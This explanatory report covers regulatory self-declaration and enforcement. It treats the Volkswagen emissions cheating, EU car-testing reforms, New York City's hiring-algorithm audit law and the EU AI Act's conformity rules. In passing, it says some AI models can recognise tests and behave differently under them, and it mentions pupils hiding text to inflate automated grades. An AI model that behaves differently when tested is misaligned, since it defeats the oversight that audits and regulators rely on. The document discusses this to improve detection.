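The California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, had carried out the laboratory tests for the study. It and the EPA asked Volkswagen to explain the difference and began testing more cars. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how employees spent more than 18 months giving regulators data and presentations that pointed to innocent technical faults. During this time the company also issued a software update that it told regulators would reduce emissions, but that actually made the cars better at detecting when they were being tested.

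Volkswagen admitted to both agencies on 3 September 2015 that its diesel cars behaved differently under test, according to a letter from the California Air Resources Board (2015). The agencies made the case public two weeks later. The Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that about 482,000 American cars were involved, with emissions up to 40 times the limit. The Justice Department later counted about 590,000 cars. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion.

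American regulators tested cars already in use, but they had missed the software since the 2009 models. Thompson and colleagues explain that those tests also took place on rollers and followed standard schedules. The law required on-road checks only for heavy vehicles.

The California Air Resources Board soon announced, in its *Statement by CARB regarding enhanced testing of modern light-duty diesel engines*, that it would use additional procedures to test all manufacturers' diesel cars. By early November 2015 it had run a new screening test, as well as the standard ones, on two larger Volkswagen group models.

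### Why European authorities missed it

European officials had plenty of warning before the diesel emissions scandal. *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017), which sets out the findings of a European Parliament committee, says the Commission and national authorities had known since at least 2004–2005 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. American authorities had caught manufacturers fitting cars (in 1995) and heavy vehicles (in 1998) with "defeat devices", the legal term for systems that weaken pollution controls outside the test. The Commission's own scientists discussed the possibility of such devices in 2013.

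Yet the committee found that no European authority had searched for such devices before September 2015. Officials blamed the gap between test and road emissions on an unrealistic test and on manufacturers tuning their cars to it. That explanation was partly right, which made fraud harder to notice because a car that emitted five times the limit on the road looked like another example of a known problem.

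In type approval, the authorities and the testing companies they appointed used only the standard laboratory test, and they did little more after approval. None of the German, Italian, Dutch or Luxembourg approval authorities had checked how cars performed on the road, according to a summary of their evidence to the committee by Transport & Environment, a campaign group.

They also had little incentive to look harder. According to the European Court of Auditors, manufacturers could choose the testing company, and most tests took place in the manufacturers' own laboratories, where they could rehearse as often as they liked. Approval authorities and testing companies earned a significant share of their income from the fees. Because approval in one country is valid throughout the EU, a strict authority risked losing business to a more lenient one. Much the same conflict of interest led auditors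 in Gujarat to report false pollution readings, but in the diesel case it also affected public authorities.

Governments were reluctant to punish their own car industries even after the scandal. The Commission opened legal proceedings against Germany, Spain, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom for not penalising Volkswagen, and against Italy over its handling of Fiat Chrysler. By February 2019 no Member State had fined a manufacturer for breaking the type-approval rules. Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi paid €1.8 billion to two German states under other laws. The Dutch consumer authority fined Volkswagen €450,000, the maximum it could impose.

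When eight countries retested diesel cars, almost all recent models exceeded the emission limits on the road, some by a factor of more than ten. Most manufacturers had not used Volkswagen's method. Some designed their cars to reduce pollution controls when the temperature was outside a range close to the laboratory's, or after about as long as a test would last. They claimed that this protected the engine, which the law allowed in some circumstances. The ICCT's *Open letter to all European Market Surveillance Authorities* (2023) points out that the EU's Court of Justice has since interpreted that exception to cover only immediate risks of damage or accident. So part of the excess pollution came from a disputed reading of the law, and a better test alone would not have settled whether those cars were legal.

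### Road tests, minimum checks and fines

The EU first changed the test, and since September 2017 new models have had to pass a road test with portable instruments as well as a new laboratory test. Manufacturers must also tell the approval authority how their pollution controls behave in different conditions. If an authority later finds that the controls behave in a way the manufacturer did not declare, the omission is itself a breach, so the authority does not have to prove that the manufacturer intended to cheat.

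Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, then introduced compulsory checks on cars already on the market. According to the European Court of Auditors, each country must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations, with a minimum of five a year. At least a fifth of these tests must cover exhaust emissions. A country with a million new registrations must therefore run at least 25 tests, including five for emissions. The auditors calculated that the Netherlands would have to test the emissions of just three vehicles a year.

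Testing even a few cars can reveal a lot because cars of the same model usually run the same software. One well-designed test can expose a fault in hundreds of thousands of vehicles, as the tests of two Volkswagens did in California. Coverage is therefore better measured in models than in cars. Even so, three vehicles are very few when a market offers hundreds of models, and the minimum does not ensure that the tests are hard to predict.

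The Commission can now test cars itself and has assigned this work to its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre. The plan in 2019 was to test 40 to 50 models a year. The EPA tested an average of 40 a year between 2009 and 2013 and missed Volkswagen's software throughout that period, so a similar number of tests is not very reassuring.

The Commission can also suspend approvals, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. For a model with 100,000 sales, the maximum fine would be €3 billion, enough to outweigh the savings from cheaper pollution controls even if the chance of getting caught were small. But the Commission can fine a manufacturer only if national authorities have not already done so. A government could therefore protect a manufacturer by imposing a small fine first, although the regulation requires fines to be dissuasive.

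The regulation also lets outside organisations with a legitimate interest in public safety or the environment test cars. Portable measuring equipment costs about €80,000, not counting staff and vehicle hire, so the auditors expected few to take part. Simpler sensors, and roadside devices that measure the exhaust of passing cars, are cheaper but less accurate. They can identify a car that emits 15 times the limit and should then be tested properly, but they cannot establish that a car is slightly over the limit.

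Some environmental groups in Germany wanted to go further and replace type approval with self-declaration, backed by road tests from an independent authority with no part in approving cars. American manufacturers already run their own certification tests, of which the EPA repeats about 15%. The proposal would focus public effort on road tests, which could expose software like Volkswagen's. It would also depend entirely on governments paying for enough of these tests, and of the Member States that had once tested cars in use, all but Sweden had stopped by 2019.

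### What the new checks have found

So far, the Commission's tests have found few problems in newer cars. The Joint Research Centre's *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* covers 2023 and looks back to 2020. In 2023 the Centre detected no failures in standard laboratory and road tests of exhaust emissions. Official tests for fuel vapour also found no violations, though pilot tests suggested that some cars might fail.

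New diesel cars have almost certainly become cleaner. Average road emissions were around 800 milligrams of NOx per kilometre for the generation sold from about 2011, and 450 for early versions of the next generation. By November 2018 the German motoring club ADAC listed 463 diesel types that had passed the new road test, which had a limit of 168 milligrams per kilometre. According to the European Court of Auditors, manufacturers could not have achieved this without better exhaust treatment.

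But the road test also has known limits. It excludes aggressive driving and temperatures below −7 °C, so a manufacturer could still design a car to keep emissions low only within those limits. Passing every standard test cannot rule this out. The auditors suggested that authorities also test cars outside the official conditions.

In June 2023 the ICCT reminded national authorities of their duty to test cars on the road and wrote that diesels from before the new test still had high emissions. Recalls had done little to reduce them. Motoring clubs tested nine recalled cars and found that a software update had cut NOx by an average of 25%, to about 590 milligrams per kilometre. That was still more than three times the limit of 180 that applied when many of these cars were new. The problem was detected only after millions of cars had been sold, and the remedy for those already on the road was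 much weaker than the rules for new ones.

### Checking software that can recognise a test

Volkswagen's software could tell an official test from ordinary driving, so repeating the test would not have exposed the cars. One drive up a mountain showed NOx emissions at about 35 times the limit. Repeating a test would also fail to expose any other software that can tell a test from ordinary use, as some AI models can. The warning sign is a large difference between results under test and in ordinary use, so an authority needs to measure both.

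Tests in real use also have to vary, because the urea-equipped Volkswagen met the limit at a steady speed on a flat road. In January 2017 the Commission advised authorities to change the standard test conditions in ways that manufacturers could not predict. But varying the tests makes results harder to compare, and a manufacturer can blame a failure on unusual conditions. Instruments used on the road are also less accurate, so the EU later set the road limit at 114.4 milligrams instead of the laboratory's 80. An authority can reduce these problems by using varied tests to find suspicious products and stricter measurements to prove a violation.

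Outsiders are useful because they may ask a question that officials haven't thought to ask or have had a reason to avoid. West Virginia University could test the cars because it could rent them without the manufacturer's help, measure the exhaust directly and compare the result with a legal limit. Software that runs on the manufacturer's own servers is harder to test this way, because the manufacturer can see who is using it and may be able to change it before anyone repeats the test.

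## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Many employers use software to score or rank job applicants. Outsiders cannot test this software as they could test Volkswagen's cars, because only the employer and its supplier see the scores. New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 to open these tools to outside scrutiny. When enforcement began in July 2023, the city became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). Academics and state auditors have since examined how well the law works.

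### What employers have to do

An employer may use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has audited it for race and sex bias within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates that it will use the tool. The department can impose fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement.

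The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a human judgement. Suppose two employers rent the same tool. One gives its score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, while the other does the reverse. The law applies only to the first employer, and an applicant cannot tell which of the two it covers.

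### How auditors calculate the impact ratio

The main result of a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool screens 800 applicants and picks 308 for an interview, its overall selection rate is 38.5%.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 300 | 120 | 40% | 1.00 |
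| White women | 300 | 120 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 28 | 28% | 0.70 |

The ratio for Black women is 0.70 (28% against 40%). An audit by sex alone would hide most of this disparity, because the ratio for all women is 0.93 (37% against 40%). The ratio for all Black applicants is 0.85. The law therefore requires auditors to report results for combinations of race and sex as well.

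Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it does not stop an employer from using a tool that scores 0.70, provided the employer publishes the figure.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules also largely let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may leave out data from certain periods if it discloses this. It may also omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because small numbers make their impact ratios unreliable. In the audits that Wright and colleagues examined, employers omitted a fifth of the impact ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups.

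The city's bias audit differs from a declaration of conformity in three ways. An outside auditor does the testing, although the employer chooses and pays the auditor, much as factories in Gujarat did under the old system. The duty falls on the company that uses the tool, not the one that made it, because the city has no power over software companies based elsewhere. And the audit only reports a number, whereas a declaration states that a product meets the requirements. But employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. An employer that decides it doesn't apply has nothing to sign or publish, so an authority has no document it could prove false.

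### A search of 391 employers

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers. They behaved like job seekers, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Wright and colleagues organised the search and verified the students' findings. Only 18 employers (5%) had published an audit, and 13 (3%) had published a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

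The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent to applicants. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates and may not be typical of employers such as warehouses or restaurants. Still, the numbers are low for tools that surveys suggest are widespread.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no evidence of compliance but can't conclude there was a breach, because nobody outside the company knows whether the law applies. They list seven possible explanations for the missing evidence, and only some involve a breach, so it would be wrong to conclude that 95% of employers broke the law.

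| Why an outsider finds nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No |
| It uses a tool but does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes |
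| It notifies applicants by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It published the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, since the audit summary must be conspicuous |

For the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, the results are consistent with anywhere from almost none to 95% of audits being missing. The team emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used hiring algorithms elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs, so the law had at least some effect.

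Some of the 23 may well have been right. The definition is difficult even for employers who want to comply. At a state senate hearing in January 2026, a representative of human resources managers said the definition had led employers to comply unnecessarily or to delay adopting tools (Gonzalez 2026, *Hearing Report*). The students found one employer that had published an audit with a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

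Wright and colleagues would solve the problem by covering every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result. They would also have employers publish their audits in one central place. The broader coverage would let an inspector tell from the software alone whether the law applied, but employers who barely look at the score would also have to pay for audits, and would lose a reason to rely on it less. Self-exemption under the AI Act raises a similar choice.

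### Why the published audits look so good

The audits the students found contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine (2%) were below 0.8. But bias auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, possibly most, tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. One employer had taken its audit down before the students began, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

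Employers decide which results the public sees, which probably lowers the share of bad results, whereas targeting in the EU's joint product tests raises it. The 2% figure therefore doesn't show how many hiring tools disadvantage a group. Some employers with bad results may also have stopped using the tool, which would be a more favourable explanation for part of the low figure.

Employers also have a financial reason to hide a bad result, because a rejected applicant or a federal agency could use it in a discrimination case. If the city counted one violation a day, a year without an audit would cost an employer at most $547,500 in fines. Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case can cost much more. The first federal settlement over a hiring algorithm, which they cite, was smaller, at $365,000. However, that case involved software that automatically rejected older applicants,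 not a low impact ratio. The maximum fine may therefore be high enough to influence employers, but only if they think the city might impose it.

### Few complaints, and most test calls went astray

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The report, published in December 2025, called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

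The department relied mainly on complaints and received hardly any. Its commissioner at the time, Mayuga (2025), told the city council only that there had not been a significant number (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by a technology vendor, reports two in two years. Timko and Schmidt, whose employer, DCI, sells bias audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that many complaints remained unresolved or had received an inadequate review, which is hard to reconcile with a total of two.

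The state auditors made test complaints by calling 311, the city's information and complaints line. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

A better hotline would help, but probably not much. Someone who buys a charger can notice that it gets hot, but a rejected applicant cannot see how the tool scored other people and may not know that the employer used one. The notice is supposed to tell them, but an employer that ignores the law is unlikely to send it. A lack of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that employers comply.

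### One problem or seventeen

The department looked for violations itself only once, when it reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and publication.

If all 17 were real violations and included the one the department found, its review caught about 6% of them. The true figure could be higher, because the state auditors called the violations potential and the department did not investigate them fully. It is also unclear how many of the 32 companies had these problems, so 17 divided by 32 cannot be treated as the share of companies in violation.

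The choice of companies was a bigger weakness. The department chose from employers that had already published audits, as listed by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Employers that had published nothing, including any that were hiding their use of a tool, could not appear in the sample.

Part of the explanation is a lack of expertise. Mayuga testified that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation could give technical advice, but the department did not consult it when deciding about potential violations. According to DLA Piper, the department also did not use its own enforcement workbook. Judging an auditor's statistical method takes specialist knowledge, but an official with a checklist can see whether a summary is missing from a website. So the department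 needed both technical advice and a routine that made its staff use it.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The lack of evidence is not reassuring, because the department had barely looked. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. However, Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, set up ways to find violations without them, or look fully into the potential violations that the state auditors had found. The changes it accepted will mostly improve how it handles cases that others bring to it.

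### More staff in 2026

The department has since become a more active enforcer. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer and competition authority. He told the council in May that the department had 409 staff and authorisation for 561, its highest number ever (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026). The department is also gaining a research and analytics division to help with data-heavy investigations, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale.

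It is unclear how much of this will go towards checking hiring tools. In May Levine listed actions against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees, a car dealer and others, but did not mention Local Law 144. In March the department had also told the council that it lacked the experience and expertise to regulate biometric recognition, according to *Testimony of Deputy Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026). By October, Levine was presenting an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

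A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office in the department, with an online portal for complaints. Intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) describes complaints about AI that breaks consumer protection law, so hiring tools might not be the office's main focus. The portal also would not tell applicants that a tool had rejected them.

At the senate hearing, Tech:NYC, an association of technology companies, suggested that the state attorney general run tests of hiring and lending systems modelled on secret shopping. It proposed the tests as an alternative to a new AI law, but they would work alongside one too. Officials could measure how a tool treats people without waiting for an applicant to suspect something, and whether or not the tool's owner thought the law applied.

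### Why European authorities could do better

New York's experience is a poor basis for predicting how well EU authorities will check the contents of a declaration. Besides their general powers over files and software, EU authorities can go directly to the company that developed an AI system, which should know how the system works and what tests were run. New York has to go through the employer, and Wright and colleagues found that neither employers nor their auditors typically have direct access to the supplier's training data.

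But legal powers matter only if an authority uses them. Wright and colleagues write that Local Law 144 gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt say that proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. Either way, the department could have read the 32 public web pages more carefully without any special powers. A European authority that waits for complaints and doesn't consult technical experts could miss just as much.

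The harder problem for Europe, as with unmarked medical apps, is finding companies that never appear on an inspector's list. How far the EU avoids null compliance will therefore depend on what providers must put on record when they decide that the strict rules do not apply to their systems.

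## What the AI Act lets providers declare for themselves

A New York employer that decides the hiring law does not cover its software does not have to publish anything. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that decides its system is not high-risk must often register it in a database and state which exemption it claims. But if the system is high-risk, the company usually assesses it alone and signs its own declaration of conformity.

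Under the Act, this company is the provider. The term covers anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A company or public body that uses the system is a deployer. The Act dates from 2024, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", changed many of the rules for high-risk systems before they took effect. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

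### High-risk systems and their requirements

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. The list includes grading exams and screening job applicants. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws or a safety component of one, and that law requires third-party assessment of the product.

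The 2026 amendment narrowed the second part. Under the new provisions, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), software used only for convenience or efficiency does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Machinery is now regulated separately. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

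The main requirements are in Articles 9 to 15. The right-hand column applies them to software that grades school exams.

| Article | What the provider must do | Exam-grading software |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable harms, reduce them and keep doing so after sale | Consider whether pupils writing in a second language get unfairly low marks |
| 10, data | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and examine it for bias | Train on essays from many kinds of school |
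| 11, documentation | Describe the system and its tests in a file before sale | Record how the software reaches a mark |
| 12, logs | Make the system record events automatically | Store when the software graded each essay |
| 13, information | Tell deployers how to use the system and where it performs badly | State the error rate for short answers |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, overrule and stop it | Let a teacher change any mark |
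| 15, performance | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Resist pupils who insert hidden text to raise their marks |

These requirements rely on words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently", whereas the standard for a phone charger specifies distances and voltages. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against thresholds that the provider itself sets in advance. The provider therefore decides how often its software may disagree with experienced teachers, much as makers of COVID-19 tests chose their own detection rates. An authority that measured a disagreement rate of 12% would still have to show that 12% was too high before it could call the declaration false.

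Harmonised standards could settle some of these questions. They are late, which is one reason lawmakers gave for postponing the rules.

### From internal control to the EU database

The Act's name for self-declaration is internal control. The whole procedure takes up four short points in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI*, and the provider has to do three things:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. This is the set of written procedures by which a company designs and tests its systems, manages data, reports incidents and assigns responsibility.
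2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements.
3. It verifies that the way it developed the system, and its arrangements for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

Annex VI does not require a new test or a reviewer from outside the development team. A conscientious provider will find mistakes by following its three steps, but a careless one can complete them using the results of poor tests and still conclude that its system complies.

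The 2026 amendment lets small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", use a simplified form for the technical documentation. Small and medium-sized companies may also simplify parts of their quality management system. These changes save money for companies with few staff, but they could leave inspectors with less documentation to check.

As with a charger, the provider must then sign a machine-readable EU declaration of conformity and keep it for ten years along with the technical documentation. Next, the provider adds the CE marking, which can be digital if the system exists only as software and users can easily reach the marking through the interface or a code.

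Registration is the step with no equivalent for chargers. Providers of most Annex III systems must enter themselves and the system in an EU database before sale. According to *Annex VIII* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the entry includes the system's purpose, a basic description of its data and logic, the countries where it is available, the instructions for use and a copy of the declaration. The technical documentation stays with the provider, but authorities will have a list of declared systems from which they could draw a random sample. They have no such list for most consumer goods.

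The list will have gaps in some sensitive areas. The European Commission's *Article 49* puts systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Entries in that section do not include the declaration of conformity. High-risk systems in critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that it did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider described in advance in its technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications, so a broad description could cover many later changes.

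### When a notified body has to take part

Whether a system needs outside assessment depends on its type and, in some cases, on whether the provider has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. The table combines the European Commission's *Article 43* with the 2026 amendment's wording for products.

| System | Standards applied in full | Standards missing or not applied in full |
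|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III | Provider chooses internal control or a notified body | Notified body |
| All other systems in Annex III | Internal control | Internal control |
| Products whose own law always requires a notified body | Notified body | Notified body |
| Products whose own law allows self-declaration if standards are applied | Self-declaration, if the standards also cover all the AI requirements | Notified body |

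If the Commission has published a biometric standard with a restriction, the notified body has to assess only the restricted part. A system that falls under both annexes goes through the conformity assessment that applies to the product.

The second row is unusual because the provider of exam-grading software may self-declare even if no harmonised standard exists, whereas a toymaker that departs from harmonised standards loses the right to self-declare. Without a standard to clarify what the law requires, the provider has more freedom to interpret it.

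For products, a mistake under another law can carry over to the AI Act. Diagnostic software in class IIa or above needs a notified body under the Medical Device Regulation, and that body must also check that the software meets the AI Act's requirements. A maker that wrongly puts its software in class I will probably also conclude that the software isn't high-risk under the AI Act, and so skip both checks.

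When a notified body takes part in assessing a biometric system, it examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation and then monitors the quality management system, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*. It can run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. Where police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, so it may later have to investigate a system that it approved.

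In an emergency, Article 46 also lets an authority allow a system into use for a limited time before the assessment is complete, for example to protect public security or people's lives (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide*, 2025).

### How a provider can exempt itself

A system used in one of the Annex III areas is not always high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, the provider may decide that it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. At least one of four conditions must apply. The system must be intended to:

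- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type;
- improve something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter;
- detect patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher whose marks have become unusually harsh, without replacing the human assessment;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating the documents.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling, a term from data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or health. Software that copies applicants' qualifications into a table might be exempt, but almost certainly not if it also gives each applicant a suitability score.

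Under the AI Act, a tool that scores applicants stays high-risk however much weight the employer gives the score. This avoids much of the trouble New York had, where coverage depended on that weight. The Cornell team that searched for New York's missing audits had recommended much the same rule.

Providers will still disagree with authorities about the less obvious cases. The Commission was due to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* was open for comment until 23 July. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

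A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before sale, show it to authorities on request and register the system. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration. Parliament and the Council kept it, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the form. The provider now only has to describe the system's purpose and name the exemption condition it relies on. The original version, in Springlex's *Annex VIII* (2024), also required a short summary of the provider's reasons and a list of the countries where the system was on sale.

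An official can still search the database for claims that look odd, such as a "narrow procedural task" for software that the provider advertises as picking the best candidates. Without the summary, however, the official has to request the assessment to learn the provider's reasons for the claim. For police and migration systems, providers do not have to name the condition even in the restricted entry.

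The larger gap concerns providers that believe their systems fall outside Annex III. They have no duty to document that view or register anything. A company might sell a general writing assistant that schools then use to grade essays. Whether the assistant falls under Annex III depends on the purpose the provider intended, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, defines by reference to the instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A provider that promotes grading in a brochure cannot avoid Annex III by excluding it in the small print. But if the provider did intend something else, a school that turns the assistant into a grading system may itself become the provider, probably without realising it. For systems like these, the EU could have the same null compliance as New York.

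### Later dates and older systems

The European Commission had expected most of the rules for high-risk systems to apply from August 2026 or August 2027. The amendment moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The articles on internal control, declarations and registration are not among the postponed provisions, but in practice they have little to apply to until the rules that classify systems as high-risk take effect.

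Systems already on the market before those dates do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amendment's recitals, which explain how the rules are meant to work, a provider that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without a conformity assessment as long as the design stays the same. A provider that sells its first copy of exam-grading software to a private school on 1 December 2027 could sell a thousand identical copies in 2028 without signing a declaration for any of them. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

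Software changes often, so many providers will lose this protection. But the provider is again the first to judge whether a change is significant, and it has a reason to call a new version a minor update or to put off an improvement that would bring the system under the rules. An inspector cannot find such systems by searching for missing declarations, because a missing declaration may be legal.

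### What an authority can demand to see

Article 74 of the AI Act gives market surveillance authorities full access to a provider's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system, when they need it for their work. They can get this access remotely, for example through a direct software connection. They don't have to wait for a complaint, so an official could pick a system from the database at random and ask for its test data the next day.

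Source code is harder to get. The authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess conformity. It must also have exhausted the tests and audits it can do with the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. These conditions protect trade secrets, and the authority can find many faults without the code. For example, it can learn more about whether exam-grading software treats some pupils unfairly by running a varied set of essays through it than by reading its code.

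The article does not mention the trained model, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how a machine-learning system behaves. A notified body can obtain access to the model as a last resort under Annex VII. Market surveillance authorities may be able to use their general power to demand access to a product's software, but a provider could dispute how far that power extends. If a system behaved differently when tested, its source code might contain nothing suspicious, because the behaviour could come from training.

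If an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days, according to the European Commission's *Article 79*. That is enough time to correct a user manual, but it may not be enough to retrain a model on better data and test it again. If the company does not act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country and notify the authorities in other countries. The measure counts as justified if neither another authority nor the Commission objects within three months.

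A separate procedure covers providers that have exempted themselves by declaring that their system is not high-risk. Under *Article 80* (European Commission), an authority with sufficient reason to doubt that claim examines the system, and if it is high-risk, the provider must bring it into compliance. Authorities may use the database for these checks. Providers are subject to a fine if they miss the deadline for compliance or if they misclassified the system to avoid the requirements.

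That motive could be hard to prove if the provider has a plausible assessment written before the sale. EU car rules avoid the problem by treating undeclared emissions behaviour as a breach in itself. An authority might argue that a wrongly exempted system was high-risk all along, so the provider also broke the duties that apply to high-risk systems. Until a court rules on this, a provider unsure whether its system is high-risk may see little financial risk in claiming the exemption and correcting any mistake if somebody notices.

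### What a false declaration can cost

Article 99, reproduced as amended in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, sets the maximum fines. A provider that breaches its duties, including by declaring conformity for a system that does not conform, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. The amendment extended the lower limit to small mid-caps, companies that have recently outgrown the small-business category, except when they use AI for prohibited purposes.

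The table shows the resulting maximum for three imaginary companies.

| Breach | Large company, turnover €10 billion | Small mid-cap, turnover €150 million | Small company, turnover €20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use of AI (€35 million or 7%) | €700 million | €35 million | €1.4 million |
| Breach of a provider's duties (€15 million or 3%) | €300 million | €4.5 million | €600,000 |
| Incorrect or misleading answers to an authority (€7.5 million or 1%) | €100 million | €1.5 million | €200,000 |

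Before the amendment, the mid-cap could have faced a €15 million fine for a false declaration. The lower limits stop a single fine from destroying a small company over an honest mistake, but they also weaken deterrence. If the annual chance of detection is eight in a thousand, as in the phone charger example, a €600,000 fine works out to an expected fine of €4,800 a year, and a careful conformity assessment could easily cost more than that.

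The maximum fine for misleading an authority is only a third of the maximum for the breach itself. A provider whose system does not comply might therefore risk a misleading answer, as Volkswagen did when American regulators first questioned its cars' emissions. A provider that is caught could face a larger penalty, since the authority can punish both offences and must consider the company's intent and cooperation. A provider that expected no further questions would be more tempted to take that risk.

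Article 99 does not list failure to register a self-exempted system among the breaches that carry fines of up to 3%, so the penalty depends on national law. The AI Office, which supervises certain systems built on general-purpose models, can fine the companies it oversees up to 3% for any breach. Those companies could therefore be fined far more for the same omission than companies penalised under national law.

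### The dispute over internal control

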